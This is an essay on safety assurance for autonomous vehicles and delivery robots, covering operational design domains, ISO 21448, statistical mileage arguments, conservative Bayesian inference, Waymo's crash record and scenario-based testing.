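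The word "dry" does not meet ISO's requirement for objective boundaries, because a test laboratory and a shopkeeper may disagree about whether paving is dry an hour after a shower. A limit such as "no water deeper than 1 mm" would settle most of those disputes. The table also has no row for fog or smoke, although ISO's list has a heading for airborne particles.

Users of the table also need to know how to treat conditions it omits. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which includes only the conditions it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. A restrictive definition is hard to apply strictly, although it sounds safer. If the table has no row for mirrored shopfronts, benches or postboxes, a strict reading excludes every street that has any of them,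 and the robot could go almost nowhere. In practice, people will treat most unlisted conditions as covered, whichever kind of definition they chose.

### Why the list cannot be completed

If the makers extend the table to twenty attributes with five values each, there are 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>, combinations. At one test a second, trying them all would take three million years.

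The problem is smaller than this number suggests, because many of the combinations never occur and many others make no difference to the robot. If failures came only from pairs of values, such as low sun with a wet surface, a few dozen well-chosen tests could include every pair. Failures that need three values together are harder to find. There are 142,500 such triples, and each test contains 1,140 of them, so fifty tests can include at most 40%. A company with enough computers can raise that share by running more tests.

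More computing power does not help if an attribute is missing from the list. Suppose mirror-like surfaces confuse the robot's camera and nobody has listed reflectivity. Each of the 9.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> combinations then includes streets with mirrored shopfronts and streets without them. A pass on a street without mirrored shopfronts is no evidence that the robot would pass on a street with them, even though both streets count as the same combination.

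In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) says engineers should keep dividing the listed situations into smaller classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as detailed as possible. To apply this rule, engineers also need to know which differences between situations make the system fail, and they run the tests partly to find that out.

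### Performance limitations and the four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for performance limitations, such as the delivery robot's tendency to mistake a reflection for open ground. ISO (2019) used "performance limitation" in the first version to mean an inadequate implementation, such as incomplete perception of a scene or a weak decision algorithm.

The full standard from ISO (2022) renames this a "performance insufficiency" and adds the "insufficiency of specification", a fault in what the designers wrote down. One of ISO's examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because the specification omits it. Neither weakness has any effect until a triggering condition activates it. An emergency braking system may have poor perception for years without consequence, then mistake a particular sign for a car ahead and brake hard on a motorway.

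ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are safe:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses the robot's path at noon, as in the tests | Low sun blinds the camera, as engineers found in a trial |
| **Unknown** | A brass band blocks the pavement; nobody has considered it, but the robot would stop | Mirrored shopfronts, before any robot has met them |

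Engineers can shrink the known unsafe area by improving the robot or restricting its use, for example by keeping it indoors for the hour before sunset. They shrink the unknown unsafe area by searching for problems, which moves each problem they find into the known area. Under the 2019 text, they are to reduce the unknown area as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". They must then argue that the remaining area is small enough.

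That argument depends on what "small" means. ISO suggests picturing the size of each area as its share of all scenarios, but its conclusion is about the probability of meeting an unsafe one, which can be very different. In a fleet of a thousand robots, an unsafe kind of scenario that each robot meets once a year will happen nearly three times a day. It matters more than a thousand unsafe kinds that each occur once a century across the whole fleet. Probability is the better measure, preferably weighted by how badly each scenario could injure someone.

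Nobody can list what the unknown area contains, so the evidence has to be indirect. A company can describe how thoroughly it searched, which analyses and experiments it used, and how rarely new problems still appeared towards the end. Estimating the chance of a new kind of event from such a record is itself a statistical problem. The company also has to choose the threshold for passing. In ISO's example of a validation target, the system must show no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of "Y" hours, where the company sets the value of Y.

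Burton and McDermid (*Closing the gaps*, 2023) criticise the standard for giving no guidance on how to set such a number, and they doubt that the number could mean much for a complex system. An engineer can foresee that poor light will affect a camera, but triggering conditions that arise from a combination of several states of the system and its surroundings are difficult or impossible to predict. Some will always remain, and the argument that they are rare is uncertain. Burton and McDermid therefore want systems that can also cope with events nobody foresaw, an ability they call resilience.

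The 2022 edition partly addresses this by adding a stage for observing the system in service. It also covers all levels of driving automation, whereas ISO had aimed the 2019 text mainly at driver assistance. A revision was still at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO (2026). The standard applies to series-production road vehicles, so the maker of a pavement robot can use its reasoning but is not obliged to. A committee draft from ISO would extend the approach to earth-moving machinery.

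### Incomplete requirements

If the list of conditions is incomplete, the safety requirements are likely to be incomplete. Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car supplier Bosch, described this problem in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020). Engineers normally study the surroundings, derive a finite set of requirements from the hazards they find, and show that the system meets them. Burton accepts that these methods would work for automated driving if the set of requirements were complete. But an open environment is too complex to specify fully in advance, and it keeps changing, so the requirements will probably omit something that matters.

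A complete list of physical conditions would not remove the difficulty, because people also leave intentions unstated. Suppose the maker of the Model D requires it to keep half a metre from people and to stop when it can't. The robot meets paramedics carrying a stretcher out of a house and stops as required, blocking the gate. A human courier would have moved out of the way without being told. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for this difference between what people intend and what they specify. They attribute it partly to the transfer of decisions from a person to a system that lacks the person's understanding of the context.

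The argument shows that a list of satisfied requirements cannot prove the robot safe, not that the robot is dangerous. Such a list cannot prove a lift or bridge safe either, because their designers also work from incomplete requirements. But lifts and bridges have a long accident record, which gives some idea of how much the requirements miss, and a new type of robot does not. Burton and McDermid do not ask for complete requirements. They accept that some risk will remain, and want companies and regulators to keep reducing it after the system is in use.

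General rules partly avoid the problem, because a rule such as "always be able to stop before an obstacle" also applies to obstacles that nobody listed. Burton describes one such set of rules, proposed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and thinks it complements lists of scenarios. The Model D could follow such a rule perfectly and still drive into a mirrored shopfront, because it can stop only for obstacles it perceives.

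### Narrowing the domain

Burton advises starting with a restricted set of scenarios that engineers can handle with high confidence, and extending it as experience grows. A maker could go further and claim that a narrow enough domain makes the open environment bounded again. The Model D, for example, might start on a single street, on dry days, between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m.

For that claim to hold, the conditions inside the narrower domain must be few enough to list. On a fenced site they may be. On a public street, restricting operation to dry days between ten and four removes rain, darkness and the evening rush, which were already listed. It does little to exclude unlisted conditions, unless they happen to come with rain or darkness. The paramedics could still arrive, or a water main burst, at noon on a dry day.

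The robot must also stay inside the domain or notice when it has left. ISO 34503 requires fallback mechanisms for leaving the domain, but its scope excludes how a vehicle should monitor the domain's attributes. The last column of the Model D's table shows how much the difficulty of monitoring varies. Position, light, load and speed need only simple sensors that work independently of the robot's main software. Detecting surface conditions, roadworks and traffic agents mostly depends on the camera. If the camera's software mistakes the sky's reflection in floodwater for open ground, the same software will report that the pavement is dry. The performance limitation that makes the water dangerous therefore also hides the robot's departure from its domain. A separate water sensor would solve this case, but nobody builds a detector for a condition missing from the list.

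Restrictions also add risks. Burton points out that a vehicle with a limit on lighting must measure the light continuously, which is one more thing that can fail. In a car that relies on a driver as backup, more limits also mean more handovers to the driver, which are inherently risky. If each of the twelve conditions in the table has a 99% chance of lasting through a delivery, and they change independently, all twelve will last through only 89% of deliveries. The robot would then cross a limit on about one trip in nine. For example, it might start to rain when the robot is halfway across a road, so the certificate should cover at least enough driving in the rain to reach the far kerb and stop there.

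People can also cross the limits. Under ISO 21448, switching a system on outside the domain given in the manual counts as misuse, even if the vehicle could have prevented it, and companies must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Narrowing the domain therefore works best with limits that the operator controls or a simple separate sensor can check, such as streets, hours, speed and load. A city official reading a certificate can put more trust in "only on these four streets, in daylight" than in "only on uncrowded, dry pavements", even if the second limit would in principle exclude more of the dangerous situations.

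### Domains that software can check

Manufacturers usually describe the domain in ordinary language, which testing software cannot use directly and two readers may interpret differently. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, wrote the ISO 34503 list in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files. Their template gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and, where sensible, a default. In their road example, the lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m, and the speed limit may not exceed a global maximum of 30. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever writes the domain must choose left or right. The software checks the entries against these rules, then exports the domain as a data file or a diagram for people to review.

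The group showed this on a sample domain for a Swedish road, without connecting it to a vehicle. The checks find missing entries, impossible values and contradictions between attributes, all of which can arise when several companies edit the same long document. They cannot show whether the file matches the street or whether the template lacks an attribute. If the Model D's table were written in Pkl, its maker would have to replace "dry" with a category or a number, but nothing would prompt anyone to add mirrored shopfronts.

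In April 2025, the industry association ASAM released OpenODD 1.0, a common format for exchanging domains (ASAM, 2025). It includes rules for including or excluding conditions and supports translation between data files, spreadsheets and human languages. Iggulden (2026) reports that Volkswagen is adopting the format for its driverless ID. Buzz vans, which are on trial in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. Andreas Richter, who manages the company's work on domains, said at ASAM's 2026 technical seminar that the industry is not always clear about the difference between an ODD, a taxonomy, a service area and a scenario. Richter wants manufacturers and authorities to work from the same definition, which would help an authority check that the domain in an application is the one the manufacturer tested.

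### Domains derived from data

Even a precise list of conditions omits how often each one occurs, and a test result can depend heavily on that. Wiesbrock gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers can both cover the whole domain and measure correctly, yet one will measure 94% accuracy with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, while the other will measure 86% with the opposite mix. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

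Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the list. Stating the probability of every combination would be impractical, so the modeller gives only the frequency of each individual attribute and describes how some attributes depend on others, as temperature depends on the season. An algorithm then calculates a probability for each combination, and testers select test cases according to those probabilities. Wiesbrock developed this method for automatic trains, modelling track types, curves, signals, weather and road crossings. A railway suits the method because the train has to monitor only a strip along the track. The probabilities for a pavement would be harder to obtain, and the method would still treat situations that differ only in an unlisted attribute as the same.

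Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary of the domain itself from records of operation. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one axis for each parameter, such as altitude or speed. Around every point they place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated ones, so one odd record cannot bring a large region into the domain. For a new condition, the method combines the heights *a* of all the bells at that place:

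*affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)*

If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside if its affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on held-back records so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of conditions like those in the records.

They tested the method on artificial shapes and on two preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres with 622,110 recorded states and one for horizontal manoeuvres with 385,925. The correct domain was already known, so they could check the results against it. With the permitted share of wrong exclusions set at 10%, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. However, it found only 59% of the test conditions that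 belonged in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one, mainly because the records contained no states from large parts of either. Half of the test conditions were spread evenly over the possible range, so the method should wrongly exclude far fewer conditions in ordinary service.

These errors are mostly on the cautious side, an advantage over simpler methods. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical domain, a boundary stretched around the outermost records still included 55% of the test points from that region. The new method included 4%, and about half a per cent once it had examples marked as outside. The affinity also falls gradually as conditions become less familiar, so a runtime monitor could use it to give an early warning.

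But a familiar condition is not necessarily safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe condition stays inside the domain if it appears in the records, and they regard the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. If a fleet of delivery robots had crossed shallow floodwater several hundred times and avoided accidents only by luck, the method would place it inside the domain. The method can also use only the parameters that somebody chose to record. If the robots never logged reflectivity, a street of mirrored shopfronts would have the same affinity as an otherwise identical street without mirrors.

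## What miles and hours of operation can show

A record of operation can also show how often a system fails. Counting failures includes those whose causes nobody anticipated, which a list of conditions would miss. If the Model D delivery robot drives into a mirrored shopfront, the collision goes into the record even if nobody had listed reflectivity as a condition. But serious failures are rare, so the counts are small and often zero.

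### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the Model D covers 3,000 miles of pavement without hitting anyone. Its true collision rate is unlikely to be zero, but a high rate would probably have produced a collision by now. If the chance of a collision is the same in every mile, *p*, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a collision is

*(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>*

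This chance drops to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3, so a robot with a rate above 3/*n* would finish the test without a collision less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by saying the rate is below 3/*n* "with 95% confidence". For the Model D, the bound is one collision per 1,000 miles. One collision during the test would raise the 3 in 3/*n* to 4.7, and two would raise it to 6.3.

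*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that people use "confidence" in two very different senses. Classical 95% confidence in this bound measures how hard the test is for an unsafe system to pass, not the probability that this robot's rate is below the bound. Anyone who wants that probability also has to judge how likely a low rate was before the test.

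California asks for 50,000 test miles in each phase of its permit process. If a car completes them without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below one per 16,700 miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles, in four urban areas where the robotaxi company Waymo operates. A car that crashed ten times as often as those drivers would still have a 13% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. The test can therefore expose a very bad system, but it cannot distinguish one that drives as well as people from one that is several times worse. To show with the same 95% confidence that it at least matches the human rate, a car would need about 740,000 crash-free miles. If a safety driver is on board, a clean record also partly reflects the driver's interventions.

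### Matching the human death rate

Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so the distances needed are longer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the shorter distance and 400 years to cover the longer one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

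The human fatality rate has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The required distance rises as this rate falls, so it is 272 million miles at the 2025 rate and 303 million at the 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects for the first quarter of 2026.

A good system can easily fail this test. A system exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a system twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe.

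Fleets have grown faster than many people expected. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, the engineering professor Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than half of them in the previous nine months. But it drove those miles as a commercial service, after authorities had allowed it onto the streets. Nobody has produced evidence on that scale before deployment, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds for the decision to grant the first permit.

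### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Their usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets this target, the zero-failure bound requires a test of three billion hours without such a failure, which would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

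Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, examined two ways to shorten the test and rejected both. One is a reliability growth model, in which engineers fix each fault they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve to the present version. They showed that such models still need excessive amounts of testing. Developers of automated cars could make a similar extrapolation from disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider this extrapolation useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for a safety claim. Most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, so their number can fall steadily while a rare and dangerous fault remains.

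The other way is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. However, two teams can easily overlook the same thing, such as mirrored shopfronts, and then both versions fail in front of the same shop. Testing whether the failures are independent at such low rates would take about as long as testing the combined system directly.

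Engineers can calculate the failure rate of an emergency stop from data on components such as its contactors, instead of measuring it in operation. They cannot do this for software, because software faults are design mistakes particular to one program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that critical software is often required to be more dependable than anyone can demonstrate, and less often more dependable than anyone can build. A system may therefore be safe enough even if its maker cannot prove it. Confidence grows slowly with operating time. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, the assessor should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 hours without failing. This argument applies to very low failure rates, but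 a modest target can be practical to test, as the Model D's 3,000 miles show.

### Counting evidence from before the test

Before a road test, a maker has usually analysed the system's design, run simulations and tested the parts. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account. The assessor first assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them with the test results. But when a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify a complete prior.

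Zhao, Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. It needs only three inputs:

- *ε*, the engineering goal, which is the failure rate the developers aimed for
- *θ*, the assessor's confidence before the road test that the system meets this goal
- *p<sub>l</sub>*, the lowest rate that current technology allows, since a tyre can burst however good the software is

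Infinitely many priors fit these inputs. The method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim that the failure rate is at most *p*. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior places probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε*, and the rest on a rate just above *p*. The second rate describes the unsafe system that is hardest to tell apart from a safe one. After *n* miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

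*θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]*

In the group's main example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the engineering goal is a hundred times lower. The formula then gives the number of miles without a death that an assessor needs to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers:

| Confidence before the test (*θ*) | Miles without a death |
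|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who gives the claim even odds before testing needs almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts at 90% confidence needs a quarter of that distance, and one who starts at 95% needs no test miles, having already accepted the claim. The dispute is therefore about how to justify this starting confidence, *θ*, rather than how many miles to drive. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. They also suggest that a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without machine learning would justify more confidence, because engineers can verify it by established methods.

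A simple subsystem can catch a frozen processor or an impossible steering command. It gives less protection against performance limitations, because it also has to perceive an obstacle before it can stop the robot. For a new type of robot in an open environment, there are few earlier systems to compare it with, and 90% confidence that it is a hundred times safer than people would be very hard to defend.

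The method requires many more miles if somebody dies during the test. With *θ* at 90% and *p<sub>l</sub>* at one death per 10<sup>15</sup> miles, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. Under the worst prior, a good system would then be nearly perfect, so even one death is strong evidence against the system being good. In another of the group's examples, with 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical calculation. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below the engineering goal, because the inputs give no grounds for believing that.

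A cautious choice of prior does not make up for poorly recorded data. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They found that recording both simply as "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. The correct label can also be hard to determine. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

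Companies can also spread the test over a gradual launch. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Peter Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with few enough vehicles that a failure in the near future is acceptably unlikely, even under the pessimistic calculation. As those vehicles accumulate miles without failing, the calculated risk per mile falls, and the operator can add more vehicles. The public still bears some risk while the evidence accumulates, but that risk is limited at each stage.

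### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes by far the largest driving record of any robotaxi operator. It reports 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. The human rates come from police reports, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. For its own cars, it counts every crash in traffic that involves contact with another vehicle or person, regardless of fault.

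| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exact. Chance alone cannot explain reductions this large. The figure for serious injuries is the least stable, because it depends on three crashes and on police reports that Waymo has to request. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

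The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A peer-reviewed article by the company's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used the same method on the first 56.7 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's record independently. They read the federal reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), which agrees well with Waymo's own figure.

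The result for cyclists is inconclusive because Waymo had only three reportable crashes with them. The ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could have been anywhere from nearly three times safer for cyclists than human drivers to nearly four times as dangerous. Waymo's newer data, which count only crashes with injuries, include 9 with cyclists where 65 would be expected. This evidence is much better, but it took five times as many miles to collect.

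### Disputes over the human benchmark

The journalist David Zipper collected objections from several researchers in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026). The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answered many of them.

The sharpest disagreement was about deaths. Waymo's cars had by then been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, compared this with the roughly 80 million miles that Americans drive per death, and on that measure Waymo looks worse. The Argument replied that this compares fatal crashes with deaths. A two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death, but as a fatal crash for each car. If their crashes are counted the same way as Waymo's, human drivers have one fatal crash per 56 million miles. It isn't clear that the Waymo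 car caused either death. In one case, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that had stopped at a light.

The Argument is right about the units, but even with that correction, two events in 127 million miles are compatible with any rate from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Both sides accept that deaths are still too few to compare, and Koopman told Zipper that about 2 billion miles would be enough. The case that Waymo saves lives therefore relies on the much larger numbers of injuries and airbag deployments. Inferring fewer deaths from those numbers is reasonable, provided that Waymo's few severe crashes are not unusually deadly.

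Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect using federal reports from all operators. Somebody was injured in 66% of comparable human crashes but only 28% of driverless ones. Among driverless crashes with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. They make driverless crashes look much less severe, but they don't affect the number of crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did.

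The average driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports that Koopman would prefer to compare robotaxis with a careful and competent driver. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can, however, compare its cars with other recent models. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

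The choice of human benchmark matters a lot in some cities. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Most of the rest is probably geographical, because Waymo gives more weight to dense central streets, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there is 90% by its own method and 76% by theirs. Waymo's method seems fairer for cars that mostly drive downtown, but the difference is best treated as a measure of uncertainty in the benchmark, which the 95% intervals do not include.

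Waymo's record combines many software versions, and Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. The cars can also request help from remote staff, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together. Waymo answers that safety researchers commonly pool versions and that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, approved its remote assistance. Even so, the record is not evidence about one fixed configuration, which is what a certificate covers.

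Hardly any of this evidence applies to other companies. No national rule in the United States requires operators to report their mileage, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common way to compare their safety claims. Jang avoided the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often, but driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, with an interval from 0 to 45. This suggests that other operators' cars also strike the vehicle ahead less often than they are struck from behind, but the ratio doesn't measure how often they crash.

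### Rare settings inside a good average

All these calculations assume that future driving will resemble past driving. The zero-failure bound assumes a constant risk per mile, which holds only if the vehicle and the mix of streets, weather and traffic stay roughly the same. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow, however small the error bars are.

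A dangerous setting can also be present in the record but too rare to change the average much. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is on a flooded street, and that a robotaxi there has an injury crash every 2,000 miles. That is 500 injury crashes per million miles, more than 130 times the average human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's comparison. Yet Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72, still 81% below the human average. If a wet season then put one mile in 100 on flooded streets, the overall rate would reach about 5.7, well above the human average.

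Such a record also contains much less evidence about floods than the total mileage suggests. Of 271 million miles, only about 27,000 would be on flooded streets. Even if the cars had driven all of those without injuring anyone, the zero-failure bound would be one injury crash per 9,000 miles. The operator can recalculate the average rate for a new city if it knows the rate in each setting and how common each setting will be there, but it cannot adjust for a setting that the log doesn't record separately.

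Real failures have followed this pattern. Zipper mentions robotaxis that drove into floodwater and through an active crime scene. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stopped at dark traffic lights. These events hardly appear in the crash statistics, because a car that blocks a junction or passes a school bus usually hits nobody. The power cut also contradicts the assumption that each mile is independent, because all the cars in a fleet run similar software, and an event that causes one to fail can cause hundreds to fail in the same hour.

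The Argument responds to such examples by asking how often they happen compared with the crashes that the cars avoid. That is the right question for a city deciding whether to keep a service on streets where it has already driven millions of miles. Waymo adds that at its scale, difficult situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car occur regularly, and that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars handled them badly. This reasoning is convincing for situations that recur every week, but the average crash rate is weak evidence of how the cars will handle a flood, a blackout or the first winter in a new city.

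### Estimating what the record has missed

Under ISO 21448, a company can cite how rarely new kinds of problem still appear in operation. With the Good-Turing method, an operator can estimate the probability that the next problem will be of a kind not yet seen.

Suppose the Model D fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events and staff have sorted them by kind. A brass band appears six times and a burst water main twice, while 300 events are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 300/1,000, or 30%. This is because if we removed one event at random and treated it as the next to arrive, there would be a 300 in 1,000 chance that the remaining 999 included no others of its kind.

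If the fleet meets one unusual event per 1,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 3,300 miles. A thousand robots each driving ten miles a day would meet about three new kinds daily. Most of these will be harmless because the robot can stop. But the robot has probably never faced any of them in a test, so the operator has a good reason to keep the fleet small until new kinds make up a smaller share of unusual events.

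The estimate depends on how staff sort the events. If they file every obstruction under "blocked pavement", few events will be the only one of their kind, and the estimated chance of something new will drop even though the streets are the same. An authority that uses the estimate should therefore fix the categories before the operator counts the events. The estimate also assumes that the next events will come from the same streets and seasons as the earlier ones, so it does not apply to a new city.

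The operating record also covers only events that are logged. If a robot misclassifies a mirrored shopfront as open pavement, but turns away for some other reason just before reaching the glass, it detects nothing unusual and logs no event.

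## What scenario tests and simulation can show

Engineers who use scenario tests don't have to wait, as an operator does, for a fleet to meet a mirrored shopfront by chance. They can put a mirror beside the Model D on a test track, or build a street of mirrored shopfronts in a simulator and send the robot down it thousands of times overnight. But they have to decide which situations to test, and a simulated street contains only what somebody programmed.

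### Building a catalogue

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of scenario. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and a distribution. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, and testers can run only concrete scenarios.

| Level | Example for the Model D |
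|---|---|
| Functional | A child runs out from behind a parked van, in front of the robot |
| Logical | Child's speed 1–4 m/s; distance at which the child appears 1–6 m; light 5–50,000 lux |
| Concrete | 2.5 m/s; 3 m; 200 lux |

Engineers draw functional scenarios from crash data, lists written by experts, and driving logs. Crash data show what has hurt people, but they mostly reflect human drivers' mistakes, and a new kind of robot has hardly any crash data. Experts can add situations that have never occurred, but only those they think of. Logs supply realistic details, such as how close to the kerb people stand, but most hours of driving contain nothing dangerous.

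European law also requires a mix of test scenarios. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to document how they selected nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, critical scenarios include edge cases and conditions such as heavy rain or low sun, and failure scenarios involve broken components.

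Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the tests have reached. If engineers divide each of the three ranges in the table into ten steps, they get 1,000 cells, and 400 tests that each fall in a different cell give 40% coverage. With twenty steps, there are 8,000 cells, and the same tests cover 5%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states how it divided the ranges.

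Testers can also count types of situation. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a generator that produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types that the public driving data could represent. Pre-crash types are NHTSA's categories for what happens just before a crash. Neither measure covers situations missing from the catalogue. Hodge and colleagues accept that their method has no absolute measure of coverage, because it is meant to find scenarios that nobody knew about.

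### What a pass shows

If the Model D stops for the child in the concrete scenario above, the test shows that one version of the software stopped in that scenario. Engineers will usually infer that the robot would also stop for a child who appears at 3.1 m instead of 3 m. That inference is safe for the brakes, which follow simple physics, but weaker for a neural network that has to recognise the child. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) notes that small changes in how other vehicles move can turn a harmless encounter into a collision.

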